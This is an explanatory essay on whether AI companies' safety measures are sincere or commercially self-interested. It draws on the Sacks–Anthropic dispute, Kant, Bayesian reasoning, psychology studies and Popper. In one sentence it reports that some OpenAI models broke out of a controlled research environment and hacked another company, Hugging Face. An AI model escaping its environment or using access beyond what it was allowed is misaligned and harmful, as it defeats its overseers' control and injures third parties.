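# Mixed motives and the untestable cynical reading of AI companies' safety conduct

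## What is in dispute when an AI company's safety measures are called self-interested?

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems also warn that such systems could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. They sometimes hold back products for this reason, and some ask governments for regulation. Critics answer that the companies issue these warnings and show this restraint because doing so is good for business.

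In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Sacks was quoting a post on X in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had shared an essay. Pietsch (2025) reported the accusation the same day in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

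It is odd to call *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) a lobbying document. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when the light goes on, the creatures are real. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" and urged the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and systems that misbehave. But a suspicious reader could point to his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things."

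Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, the dispute seems to have grown out of SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose more about their safety practices and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly back the bill. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". Clark said Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard, and that simple rules with thresholds to spare startups could help everyone.

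The quarrel resumed, more loudly, in September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Members of Congress from both parties echoed his alarm within two days, as Axios' *The AI twilight zone* recounts. That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the response from Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's science council. He told the companies to slow down by themselves and to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". From the left, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work.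 In October, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) made a similar case in a business magazine. These critics agree on little except the cynical reading, the view that a company's safety measures are self-interest in disguise.

### The companies and what they do

The companies are mostly American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. A safety measure is anything such a company does or declines to do that it justifies as reducing harm from AI. Examples include Clark's essay, Anthropic's support for SB 53, and Amodei's promise on Anthropic's behalf, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), to give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company's work, much as an employee would have.

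A restraint is a safety measure that holds back a product, a sale or a capability. OpenAI provided an example after some of its models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. It paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August it was still keeping some of its largest training runs on hold (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

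Any of these can bring a private benefit, meaning whatever the company gains apart from preventing harm, such as revenue, recruits, reputation or an edge over rivals. The sums are large enough to invite suspicion. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at a rate of $65 billion a year, while the company was preparing a stock-market listing.

### Four questions that get confused

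People who argue about whether an AI company's safety measures are self-interested are often arguing about different questions. They may disagree about whether the danger is real, whether the company believes it is, why the company acts, or whether its measures do any good. Answering one question rarely settles the others.

Whether fear of AI is justified is a separate question from whether it is sincere. Sacks thinks the fear is overblown ("I think this is becoming a panic", he told an interviewer for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). If he is right, Clark's frightened child has mistaken a pile of clothes on a chair for a monster, but the child isn't lying or pursuing a strategy. And even if the danger is real, someone may still be exploiting the fear of it for profit.

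Seymour's article, whose summary calls the warnings an "extinction fantasy", moves quickly from claiming that the danger is unreal to claiming that the people warning about it have something to sell. The first claim gives some support to the second, because a clever person who kept warning about a plainly imaginary danger would need some other reason, and money is an obvious candidate. That support weakens when many people without a financial stake are worried too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. This is decent evidence that a person can hold the fear without a financial stake, but it doesn't prove the fear correct or show why a particular company supports a particular bill.

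A company can also believe in a risk and act mainly for another reason. It might be convinced that AI will help criminals break into hospitals, but back a licensing law chiefly because its smaller rivals couldn't afford the licence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but says that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock-market listing. That inference is open to dispute, because perhaps Amodei thinks a richer Anthropic is a safer one. But Karpf is at least asking the right question, which is how much weight the concern carries when it conflicts with other aims.

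Whether a safety measure helps is a separate question from the company's motives. Karpf doubts that the outside evaluators Amodei wants to let in would be much of a check, because evaluators paid well by the industry's own funders would depend on the people they are supposed to watch, while those earning a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn would eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. This objection applies even if Amodei's motives are good. A rule can also do good even if its sponsors profit from it. Kahn compares AI rules to food-safety rules, which big restaurant chains probably do find easier to meet than a family business does, but which still leave the public better off.

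### Sincere, strategic and mixed accounts

Three definitions clear up most of the confusion about motive. A company might finish a new model, discover that it is good at writing malicious software, and hold it back.

On the sincere account, the company acts because it wants to prevent the harm, and it would act the same way without the private benefit. It would withhold the model even if no customer, regulator or job applicant ever heard about the decision.

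On the strategic account, the company takes safety measures for private benefit and would stop if the benefit went away. For example, it withholds a model because banks pay extra for a supplier with a reputation for being careful, and it would release the model if they stopped paying extra.

On the mixed account, a company acts from both self-interest and concern for safety, so whether it takes a safety measure depends on how much the measure would hurt its business. It might, for example, delay a model's release by a month but not by a year.

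None of these possibilities quite covers self-serving belief, which may be the most common case in real life. A self-serving belief is honestly held but shaped by the believer's interest in its being true. For example, an executive with a large shareholding might think hard about what would be best for the world and sincerely conclude that her company should stay in the lead. Amodei's essay contains similar reasoning. It argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast would be reckless, and that the right course is therefore a careful company that also succeeds commercially. The argument may well be sound, but one would also expect the head of such a company to find it persuasive, and he can't tell by introspection whether he believes it because it is sound or because it suits his interests.

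The same suspicion applies to both the accusers and the defenders. Sacks is a technology investor, and the belief that AI is safe enough to leave alone suits his interests. When the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", his firm had, by his own account, already invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). An interest in a conclusion is a reason to check the argument more carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

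### Whose motive?

An AI company is a few thousand people who want different things, though the discussion so far has treated it as one person with its own wants and beliefs. Some founders want to prevent a disaster, some engineers want to work on the most interesting problem in the world, and most investors want to make a profit.

Suppose five people are deciding whether to delay a model. Two are afraid of it, and the other three think a delay will please corporate customers, so all five vote to delay. A year later a similar model comes up, but the customers have stopped caring, and the vote is three to two against delay. The two frightened members were sincere both times, and everything they told the newspapers was true. Yet the company did what one would expect on the strategic account.

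This suggests a workable definition of a company's motive as whatever would have to change for the company's decision to change. Sometimes that depends on one person, if the chief executive has the final say and can resist investors, but often it doesn't. The people who influence the decision also change over time, because worried people can quit, as Coxon did, and new shareholders can arrive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its charter names a public purpose alongside profit. The charter permits directors to give up some profit for safety but doesn't determine how much they will give up.

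Some of the best-known exchanges involve less disagreement than they appear to, because one side is judging individuals and the other is judging a company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, answered Sacks by saying that, after many years of weighing corporate talk, he thought people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He may be right about both men, but Sacks had accused a company of running a strategy, and a company can do that even if its best-known people are sincere. Their sincerity might even make the strategy work better. Albergotti also quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are truly worried but calls the company's mission hypocritical because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem while it goes on building AI. Shapira's criticism of the organisation and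 Albergotti's defence of two individuals could both be correct.

### Why the motive matters

It would be reasonable to ask why anyone should care. If a dangerous model stays in the drawer, it stays in the drawer.

Motive matters because it helps outsiders predict what a company will probably do when safety and profit conflict. In a hypothetical case, two companies each expect a private benefit of $20 million from delaying a model. The first would also give up as much as $50 million to prevent the harm from an earlier release, while the second doesn't care about the harm at all. If the delay costs $10 million, both companies delay, and outsiders can't tell them apart. At $40 million, the first delays and the second releases. At $60 million, the first still delays, but only because its concern and the private benefit together outweigh the cost. At $80 million, both release.

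The people in this dispute are mostly making forecasts of this kind, even if they don't say so. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit", which invites readers to expect the same next time. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals as soon as they get in its way. A legislator choosing between binding rules and voluntary promises needs to know whose forecast is closer to the truth, and won't learn that from years of conduct at the $10 million end of the scale.

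### How evidence bears on a suspicion

Suppose a driver takes her car to a mechanic she doesn't know. Before he says anything, she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that he invents repairs. That is her prior, the probability she gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence at hand.

A mechanic tells a customer that her brakes need replacing. Suppose a crooked mechanic would say this to 80% of customers and an honest one to 20%. The statement is then four times as probable if he is crooked as if he is honest, and this factor of four is the likelihood ratio. If her starting odds that he is crooked were one to four, multiplying them by the ratio makes them even. If he had said the brakes were fine, the ratio would have been a quarter, and the odds would have fallen to one to sixteen, or a probability of about 6%. If both kinds of mechanic had been equally likely to say what he said,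 the ratio would have been 1, and her odds should not have changed.

Now suppose he does say the brakes are fine, and she thinks he is winning her trust so that he can sell her a gearbox next year. She could be right, since some mechanics do work that way. But if she takes an expensive diagnosis as greed and a cheap one as groundwork for greed, her suspicion is unfalsifiable, and nothing he says about her car can count in his favour. Her brother, who trusts the man completely and puts every large bill down to thoroughness, holds an equally unfalsifiable view.

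Much of the evidence the two sides cite is about equally likely whether a company's motives are sincere or self-interested. Sacks told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and Anthropic has not stopped building. A company that only wanted money would continue, but so would one that believed, as Amodei says he does, that the technology passes to worse hands if careful developers drop out. Continuing is therefore weak evidence either way, and readers fall back on what they already believed. Karpf sees this happening with Amodei's essay, in which readers who already think of him as the good one in the industry find responsible leadership and those who think he is a huckster find more hucksterism.

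Coxon's resignation looks more informative, at least about Coxon, because people seldom leave a well-paid job over a fear they don't have. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). If he is right, it is very weak evidence of anyone's fears. But his claim is about what particular people did in a particular week, so messages, payments or Coxon's next employer could be evidence for or against it.

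## Does a safety measure's profitability show that it is insincere?

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a prudent merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child. His customers get honest service, but Kant pointed out that this is not enough to show that the merchant acts from duty, because in a busy trade his own interest requires a fixed price.

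Kant then went further and concluded that the merchant acted "merely from a self-serving aim". He could do so because he had invented the merchant and could give him any motive he liked. Critics of a real company see a safety measure, the equivalent of the merchant's fixed price, and see that it is profitable. They have to argue from those facts to the company's motive.

In *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (RealClearMarkets, 2026), Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a professor of public affairs, writes that Anthropic spends millions lobbying for regulation and that strict rules would protect a company of its size from smaller competitors. He therefore thinks it is reasonable to ask whether its altruism and its interests are "aligned a bit too neatly". That alignment is a fair reason to look harder, but it mostly isn't evidence of insincerity.

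Kant had a practical reason to care about the merchant's motive. He wrote that good conduct resting on a motive other than duty is "contingent and precarious", because that motive will sooner or later favour bad conduct. *Kant on Moral Worth* (Simmons, 1989) gives the example of a shopkeeper who is honest for profit and starts cheating once she has cornered the market. An AI company that holds a model back only because banks pay for caution is no more dependable than this shopkeeper.

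### Would they have done it anyway?

The merchant might be both prudent and honest. An act is overdetermined when it has two or more motives, each sufficient to produce it alone. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Henson proposed two ways of judging such acts, which Nicol (2000) defines in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*. On the "fitness report" model, a dutiful act has moral worth if the motive of duty was present and would have sufficed by itself, even if other motives would have sufficed too. On the "battle citation" model, it has moral worth only if the person acted from duty without help from other motives, when their inclinations were indifferent or opposed to the act. A merchant whose honesty is profitable can meet the first standard, but he can't meet the second until honesty starts to lose him money.

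The fitness report is very close to the sincere account of a company. The battle citation requires more, and it isn't obvious that anyone should want companies to earn one. *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth* (Banham, 2011) reports Henson's view that nobody has a duty to get into the kind of situation that calls for one. If customers reward careful AI developers, outsiders will have fewer chances to see which developers would be careful without that reward, but it would be perverse to want safety to lose money so that companies can show their character.

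Barbara Herman, another Kant scholar, objected that a motive can be sufficient today and still lead to the right act only by luck. *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive* (Isserow, 2022) explains the objection: someone moved by both duty and sympathy may do right when the two agree, then do wrong when sympathy favours the wrong thing. Nicol mentions one of Herman's examples, a kindly person who ends up helping a museum thief.

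The difficulty is that "sufficient" is ambiguous. A company's fear of a model might be enough to delay it for a month when investors don't care either way, but not nearly enough when they object. If a fitness report requires only that the fear be enough without help from other motives, the company passes, but the public was lucky that the investors didn't object. *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (Banham, 2011) explains that if a fitness report requires the fear to prevail over any opposition, it is hard to distinguish from a battle citation.

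Herman's own solution was to ask which motive the agent acted on. Other incentives may be present, and may favour the same act, so long as the agent doesn't adopt them as reasons. Some philosophers find this close to incoherent. Isserow quotes Lewis White Beck, who saw an "open contradiction" in having two motives for an act and acting purely from one. Ferguson, in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, reports a similar criticism from Noa Latham. Kantians reply that an incentive doesn't become a motive until somebody chooses to act on it. That may work for people, but it is harder to apply to a company, where people with different motives can vote for the same delay.

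For companies, then, it is useful to ask Henson's question, whether they would have taken the safety measure without the profit, and to add Herman's objection by asking how much resistance they would have overcome to do so. Forecasts of a company's conduct depend on the answer, and one observed act can't supply it. The company withheld its model while the banks were paying for caution, and nobody can observe the same company making the same decision without the banks. Kant thought that even the most strenuous self-examination never fully uncovers a person's hidden incentives, but he was asking for certainty, and a legislator can act on a judgment that is probably right.

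### What the profit does to the odds

Suppose a hundred AI companies are each deciding whether to withhold a dangerous model. Sincere concern about the harm would be enough on its own to make 30 of them withhold it, and profit would be enough on its own for 50. The two motives are independent, so concern is as common among the companies with a sufficient profit motive as among the rest. This means 15 companies have both motives, 15 have only the concern, 35 have only the profit motive, and 35 have neither and release the model.

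An observer who knows nothing else about a company should assign a 30% probability to its concern being sufficient. If she learns that it has withheld the model, she can narrow it down to one of 65 companies, 30 of which have sufficient concern, so her probability rises to about 46%. If she then learns that withholding the model was worth doing for the money alone, 50 companies remain, 15 of them with sufficient concern, and her probability returns to 30%.

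She has no reason to lower her estimate any further. Every company with a sufficient profit motive withholds the model, whether or not it is sincere, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The profit motive therefore stops the decision from counting as evidence of concern, but doesn't make it evidence of insincerity.

*When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010), a review of research on how people reason about causes, distinguishes explaining away from discounting, which critics of AI companies tend to conflate. Explaining away is when learning of another cause returns belief in the first cause to where it started, and discounting is when that belief falls below its starting point. In the review's example, someone who has just bought automatic sprinklers sees wet grass in the morning and takes it as a sign that they work, then reads that it rained overnight. The rain is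 a good reason to stop treating the grass as evidence about the sprinklers, but not a reason to think they are broken.

The result depends on the numbers, but changing them doesn't help the cynic much. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* that belief falls all the way back only if the known cause was certain to produce the effect. If the profit would have persuaded just 60% of the companies without sufficient concern, the observer ends up at about 42%, still above her prior of 30%. If a measure has so many possible benefits (customers, recruits, friendlier regulators) that profit suffices in 90 of the hundred companies, seeing the measure raises her belief only from 30% to 32%. The measure was hardly evidence of sincerity in the first place, so discovering a profit can barely lower her belief.

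### When concern and profit exclude each other

Morris and Larrick, in a 1995 analysis that Khemlani and Oppenheimer summarise, listed what determines how far belief in a cause should fall: how common that cause was beforehand, how reliably each cause produces the effect, how many other causes there are, and whether the causes are independent. In the example of the hundred companies, the cynic has to dispute independence. His estimate of sincerity can fall below the prior only if the motives are negatively correlated, so that sincere concern is rarer among companies that profit from safety than among the others.

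The table keeps 30 companies with sufficient concern and 50 with a sufficient profit motive, and changes only how many have both.

| Relation between the motives | Companies with both | Belief in sufficient concern after the measure | Belief after learning that profit sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negatively correlated | 10 | 43% | 20% |
| Independent | 15 | 46% | 30% |
| Positively correlated | 20 | 50% | 40% |

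A negative correlation is plausible. A board that wants growth may choose a chief executive who is quick to see how anything, including safety, could make money, and such a person may be less willing to lose money on principle. Colleagues who would have accepted the loss may resign. Investors may have a similar influence. Sheehan points out that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and he doubts that its board would always put society ahead of its major investors. This is a better argument than the one about neat alignment, because it concerns what happens when safety isn't profitable. But investors who punish every loss would make sufficient concern rare at all companies, whether or not a particular measure was profitable, which is more a reason for a lower prior than for a negative correlation.

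The correlation between fear and profit could also be positive. Cruz and colleagues describe two kinds of mosquito that carry the same disease. If both seldom bite but nearly always bite together, then learning that one has bitten you makes a bite from the other more likely. Fear and profit might likewise go together because founders who are frightened of AI tend to hire frightened engineers, who would leave a reckless company. Caution would then be profitable because the concern is real.

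Cynics often bring up competition. Fierce competition is a reason to trust AI companies less in general, but it also makes it a mildly good sign that safety pays at a particular company, because that is where a sincere company could stay in business. Take the independent hundred again, and suppose that the market ruins ten of the 15 companies that would withhold the model even though it didn't pay. Of the 90 survivors, 20 (22%) have sufficient concern. Among the 50 survivors for which safety pays, 15 (30%) do.

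There are too few leading AI companies to estimate this correlation from data, so a critic who relies on it has to argue for the mechanism behind it.

### Ten profitable measures in a row

The cynic's best reply is to look at the pattern of a company's decisions rather than at single measures. Suppose a sincere company would take a costly measure in one decision out of five and a profitable one in the other four, while a purely strategic company would take only profitable ones. An observer sees a company take profitable measures in ten decisions out of ten. A strategic company would produce that record with probability 1, and a sincere one with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The likelihood ratio is roughly nine to one in favour of the strategic account. An observer who initially gave the sincere account 30% should now give it about 4%.

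This is consistent with the example of the hundred companies, where the observer looked at a single decision in which safety was known to be profitable. Here the observer is looking at a mix of decisions. Each profitable measure counts slightly against the company because a sincere company might have taken a costly one instead, so the evidence against its sincerity is the absence of costly measures.

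A run of profitable measures is weaker evidence of insincerity if sincere companies rarely accept a loss. The figure of one in five is invented, and a company that accepted losses that often might not last long. If a sincere company accepts a loss in only one decision in twenty, the probability that ten measures in a row are profitable is about 0.6, and seeing them lowers the observer's belief that the company is sincere only from 30% to 20%.

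The public record is also a biased sample. Publicity is often the whole benefit of a profitable measure, so companies publicize it, whereas a project they quietly cancel may never be reported. If outsiders hear of every profitable measure but only half of the costly ones, about one in nine of a sincere company's visible measures will be costly. The probability of seeing ten profitable ones in a row is then 0.31, and the ratio shrinks to about three to one. The ten decisions may also not be independent. If they all date from a boom in which corporate customers paid extra for caution, the evidence they provide is closer to that of one or two independent decisions.

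In theory, a single costly measure refutes the purely strategic account, but strategic companies also take losses by mistake. If a strategic company does so in 5% of its decisions, the probability of exactly one costly measure in ten is about 32% for that company and 27% for a sincere one, which barely separates the two accounts. Two costly measures in ten favour the sincere account by about four to one.

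This assumes that people can agree on which measures were costly. If the cynic reclassifies each loss as an investment in reputation, he will count every measure as profitable, even at a perfectly sincere company, and the pattern will no longer be evidence of a company's motives.

### How much weight does a company put on safety?

Many companies probably belong somewhere between sincere and strategic. The mixed account can be written as a simple rule. Let G be the net private gain from a safety measure, meaning the private benefit minus the cost, so that G is negative when the measure loses money. Let H be the harm that the company thinks the measure will prevent, in dollars. Let w be the weight it puts on safety, or how many dollars it would give up to prevent a dollar of harm to other people. The company takes the measure if

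G + wH > 0.

A purely strategic company has a weight of zero. For any other company, its decisions set limits on the weight.

Suppose a company delays a model at a net loss of $30 million to prevent what it estimates is $100 million of harm. The weight it gives to preventing a dollar of harm, relative to a dollar of its own profit, must then be at least 0.3. A year later it refuses to cancel another model because cancelling would lose it $90 million, even though it would prevent $150 million of harm. So its weight is at most 0.6. Then it tightens its security, which prevents $100 million of harm and also brings in $10 million of new business. Any company with a weight above −0.1 would do that, so this rules out only companies that want the harm to happen.

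From these limits, we can predict that the company would accept a loss of $20 million to prevent $100 million of harm and would refuse a loss of $70 million, but we can't predict what it would do at $45 million. Even a hundred additional profitable measures like the new security wouldn't narrow that range.

Even a measure taken at a loss doesn't establish the sincere account. The delay that lost $30 million may have cost $50 million and brought in $20 million of goodwill. Without the goodwill, the company would have needed a weight of 0.5 to delay the model, and outsiders know only that the weight lies between 0.3 and 0.6. If it is 0.4, the company needed both motives. That is the reverse of overdetermination, in which either motive would have been enough, but in both cases outsiders see only that the company delayed a model and had two reasons to do so.

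A bigger problem is that H is the company's own estimate. If its managers thought the second model would do only $50 million of harm, then refusing to lose $90 million shows that the weight they put on safety is below 1.8, which barely constrains it. Outsiders might read the refusal as callousness when the managers were unconvinced of the danger. Self-serving belief makes this worse, because people may find a danger less convincing when they would have to pay to prevent it. A company whose estimates shrink in this way will act as if it put little weight on safety, while its executives truthfully say that they care a great deal. A forecast depends on the weight multiplied by the estimate, which is the most the company will pay to prevent the harm.

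### Why profit looks like proof

People still take profit as a sign of insincerity, and psychologists have some idea why. In the late 1970s, Shaklee and Fischhoff tested whether people stop looking for causes once they have found a sufficient one, in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*. They gave 165 volunteers short descriptions of 24 everyday events, each with two facts that might explain it. In one, Susan gives $25 to a cancer research fund. Someone close to her has recently died of cancer, and she also often gives to charity.

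Shaklee and Fischhoff found that mentioning a second fact made almost no difference to how likely people thought it was that the first had contributed to an event. But when people were told that one fact had definitely contributed, they gave the other a lower probability in 44 of 48 comparisons, by 0.12 on average. Shaklee and Fischhoff called this the principle of minimal causation, and warned that the order in which people hear about causes can decide which one they dismiss. Newspapers report AI companies' revenue, while the fears of the people involved are private, so most observers will notice the financial motive first.

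The habit seems to be fragile. In a later experiment, 53 people answered both versions of the question side by side and were told to be as accurate as they could. They lowered the probability of the other cause 38% of the time, raised it 33% of the time and otherwise left it unchanged, and the average drop almost disappeared. Lowering it isn't always a mistake, either. Shaklee and Fischhoff point out that if both reasons had influenced Susan, she might have given more than $25. By the same logic, a safety measure exactly as big as profit would justify gives little sign of another motive, but one that goes well beyond that needs some further explanation.

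People also seem to resent good deeds that benefit the person doing them. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, had 162 adults read about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Readers who saw only a version where she worked at a homeless shelter rated his morality 4.75 on a nine-point scale, while those who saw only a version where she worked at a coffee shop rated it 5.62. Readers who saw both versions rated him about the same in each.

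In another of their experiments, a business owner spends millions to attract customers. People rated him at 5.70 if he gave the money to charity and 6.34 if he spent it on advertising, a marginally significant difference. When the researchers reminded other participants what else he could have done with the money, the ratings reversed, to 6.53 for charity and 5.49 for advertising. Newman and Cain think that a profitable good deed makes people imagine the same deed done selflessly, while an advertising campaign doesn't make them think of charity. If they are right, people would compare a company that takes a profitable safety measure with one that acts selflessly, but wouldn't hold a rival that does nothing to that standard.

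They found something similar with a real company. The clothing retailer Gap had pledged half its profits from certain products to fighting diseases such as AIDS. People who read only about the donation rated Gap's morality at 7.12. Mentioning that Gap kept the other half lowered the rating to 5.93. This removed nearly all the credit for the donation, but did not push the rating below the 5.86 given by people who had read nothing about the campaign.

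People may resent the profit less than the claim to moral credit. In *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, Hafenbrädl (2026) repeated the volunteer study with a larger sample and found the same gap, 4.63 against 5.33. The gap disappeared (5.07 against 5.09) when the man admitted at his interview that he was only there to get a date. In another experiment, participants rated a resort owner who cleaned up a beach for his paying guests as less moral if he advertised the clean-up than if he kept quiet about it, although he made the same money either way. So people might resent a company less if it said openly that its safety measures were good for business.

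However, these experiments mostly concern blame. The stories of the volunteer and the resort owner stated that the men were acting in their own interest, so readers did not have to infer a motive. The experiments help explain why a profitable safety measure irritates people, but they are weaker evidence that people misjudge the motives behind it.

Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner found in 1998 that people overestimate how much self-interest influences others. For example, people overestimated how much a payment would increase their peers' willingness to give blood. Someone with this bias might believe that profit is sufficient in 90 of the hundred companies when the true number is 50. After seeing the measure, she would then put the chance of sufficient concern at 32%, when she should put it at 46%.

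Dismissing cynicism about AI companies as a reasoning error would still be unfair. Cruz and colleagues report that people usually explain away less than they should in probability tasks, and Khemlani and Oppenheimer cite a 1998 review for the argument that discounting is less common than psychologists had assumed.

### Tobacco, oil and a suspicious prior

There are also good historical reasons to distrust companies that talk about the safety of their own products. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a US federal judge, ruled that the big cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking, including by falsely marketing "light" cigarettes as less harmful. Light cigarettes are a fairly clear example of a safety measure that was profitable but didn't protect anyone. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed that scientists at the oil company Exxon had been forecasting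 global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on climate science.

Cases like these should affect the observer's prior. Suppose they persuade her to start at 10% instead of 30%. If profit again suffices for half of the companies, her estimate rises to 18% when she sees one withhold its model, then returns to 10% when she learns that profit was sufficient. She is still deeply suspicious, and she may be right, but her suspicion comes from the history of tobacco and oil, not from the profit on this particular measure.

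How much the history should lower the prior is debatable. These companies became famous because lawsuits and leaked documents revealed very bad conduct, while honest makers of safety products don't attract exposés. The cases also differ because tobacco and oil companies denied a danger that their own researchers had found, while AI companies advertise one. A cynic can answer that in each case the company said whatever was profitable, and light cigarettes do show that a company can sell a reassuring safeguard like any other product. But that is a better reason to test whether an AI company's safeguards work than to assume that its executives don't believe their own warnings.

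## When does the cynical reading stop being testable?

A cynic who counts every loss as an investment in reputation can explain anything an AI company does. The philosopher Karl Popper came across such theories as a student in Vienna and decided that their apparent strength, the ability to explain everything, was what was wrong with them.

In 1919 Popper was helping the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, work with children in working-class districts. Popper (1962), in *Science*, recalled telling Adler about a case that didn't seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it without difficulty, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that this case had presumably now been added to it.

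Popper illustrated the problem with two men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other dies trying to save a child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior. The first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper couldn't think of anything a person might do that the theory wouldn't fit. If it would fit any behavior, then fitting what someone actually did is no reason to believe it, although its admirers thought this flexibility was the best thing about it.

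A driver who distrusts her mechanic may see even a cheap diagnosis as preparation for selling her a gearbox. A cynic about AI can reason the same way. If one company releases a dangerous model, the cynic says it wanted the revenue. If another withholds its model and loses $40 million in sales, the cynic says it wanted a reputation for caution.

Popper contrasted Adler's theory with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so some stars should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Nobody before Einstein would have expected this, and if astronomers in 1919 had found the stars in their usual positions, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that a successful prediction should count in its favour only if it could have failed. He also thought that testability comes in degrees,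 which is useful here because cynics differ a good deal in how much they rule out.

Popper did not conclude that Adler was wrong. He thought that Adler and Freud had seen some important things, and that an untestable idea can develop into a testable theory. So a version of the cynical reading may be untestable and also true, but its supporters can't cite the company's conduct as evidence for it.

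### The theory that everyone is selfish

The cynical reading resembles psychological egoism, an older and broader theory. Feinberg's *Psychological Egoism* (1978) defines it as the view that people can want only their own self-interest for its own sake. Egoists admit that people help each other, but think they do it only as a means to something for themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. An egoist might say that she wanted to feel like a hero, or to avoid blame for leaving him there, or something along those lines. That last, open-ended option lets the egoist keep the theory even if Pam hates attention and nobody knew she was in the building.

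Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), noticed that an egoist can easily win the argument by broadening the meaning of "self-love". Every desire that people act on is their own, and so is the pleasure of satisfying it. If that makes the desire self-love, Butler wrote, then "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love". But people would then need new words for the obvious difference between a man who coolly works out what will benefit him and one who ruins himself to help a friend or hurt an enemy.

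Butler also pointed out that people get pleasure from a thing only if they already want it. They enjoy eating food more than swallowing stones because they have an appetite for food. Feinberg applied the same idea to a possibly apocryphal story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln stopped a coach to pull some piglets out of a slough, then told his companion that this was "the very essence of selfishness", because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. Feinberg answered that leaving the piglets in the mud wouldn't have bothered Lincoln if he had cared nothing about them.

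If AI executives delayed a model only so that they could sleep at night, as a version of Lincoln's argument would say, then they were worried about the model, which the cynic was supposed to be denying. Butler's point doesn't answer the cynic so easily for every benefit, though. If a company delays a model to keep its engineers happy, somebody there must care about the danger, but the executives who decide on the delay can benefit from it without being worried themselves.

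Feinberg's broader complaint was that egoists don't say what would count against their theory. Hauptli (2013) summarizes the argument in *Hauptli's Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"*. In the ordinary sense of "selfish", some acts could be unselfish, so an egoist who calls every possible act selfish has changed the meaning of the word, apparently to "motivated". The theory then amounts to the claim that all motivated acts are motivated, which is true but isn't a discovery about human beings. Anyone who adopts the new meaning will also have to distinguish selfish acts done out of regard for other people from those done out of regard for oneself, which is the distinction originally in dispute.

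The cynical reading also stops being testable if a company's "interest" is defined to include whatever the company decides to do. Every safety measure is then self-interested by definition, so we learn nothing by calling it that. We can avoid this by not counting the prevented harm as a private benefit to the company, however much its directors wanted to prevent it.

Some egoists can answer this objection. Hauptli quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that everything could be red, even though we would then have no word for it. An egoist can likewise keep the ordinary meaning of "selfish", admit that an unselfish act is conceivable, and claim that nobody has ever performed one. For a similar reason, Feinberg took egoists who appeal to self-deception more seriously than the others. They argue that people often hide their motives from themselves, so perhaps they always do. Feinberg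 called this argument "not fallacious, but inconclusive", because it generalizes from some cases to all without the evidence needed to do so.

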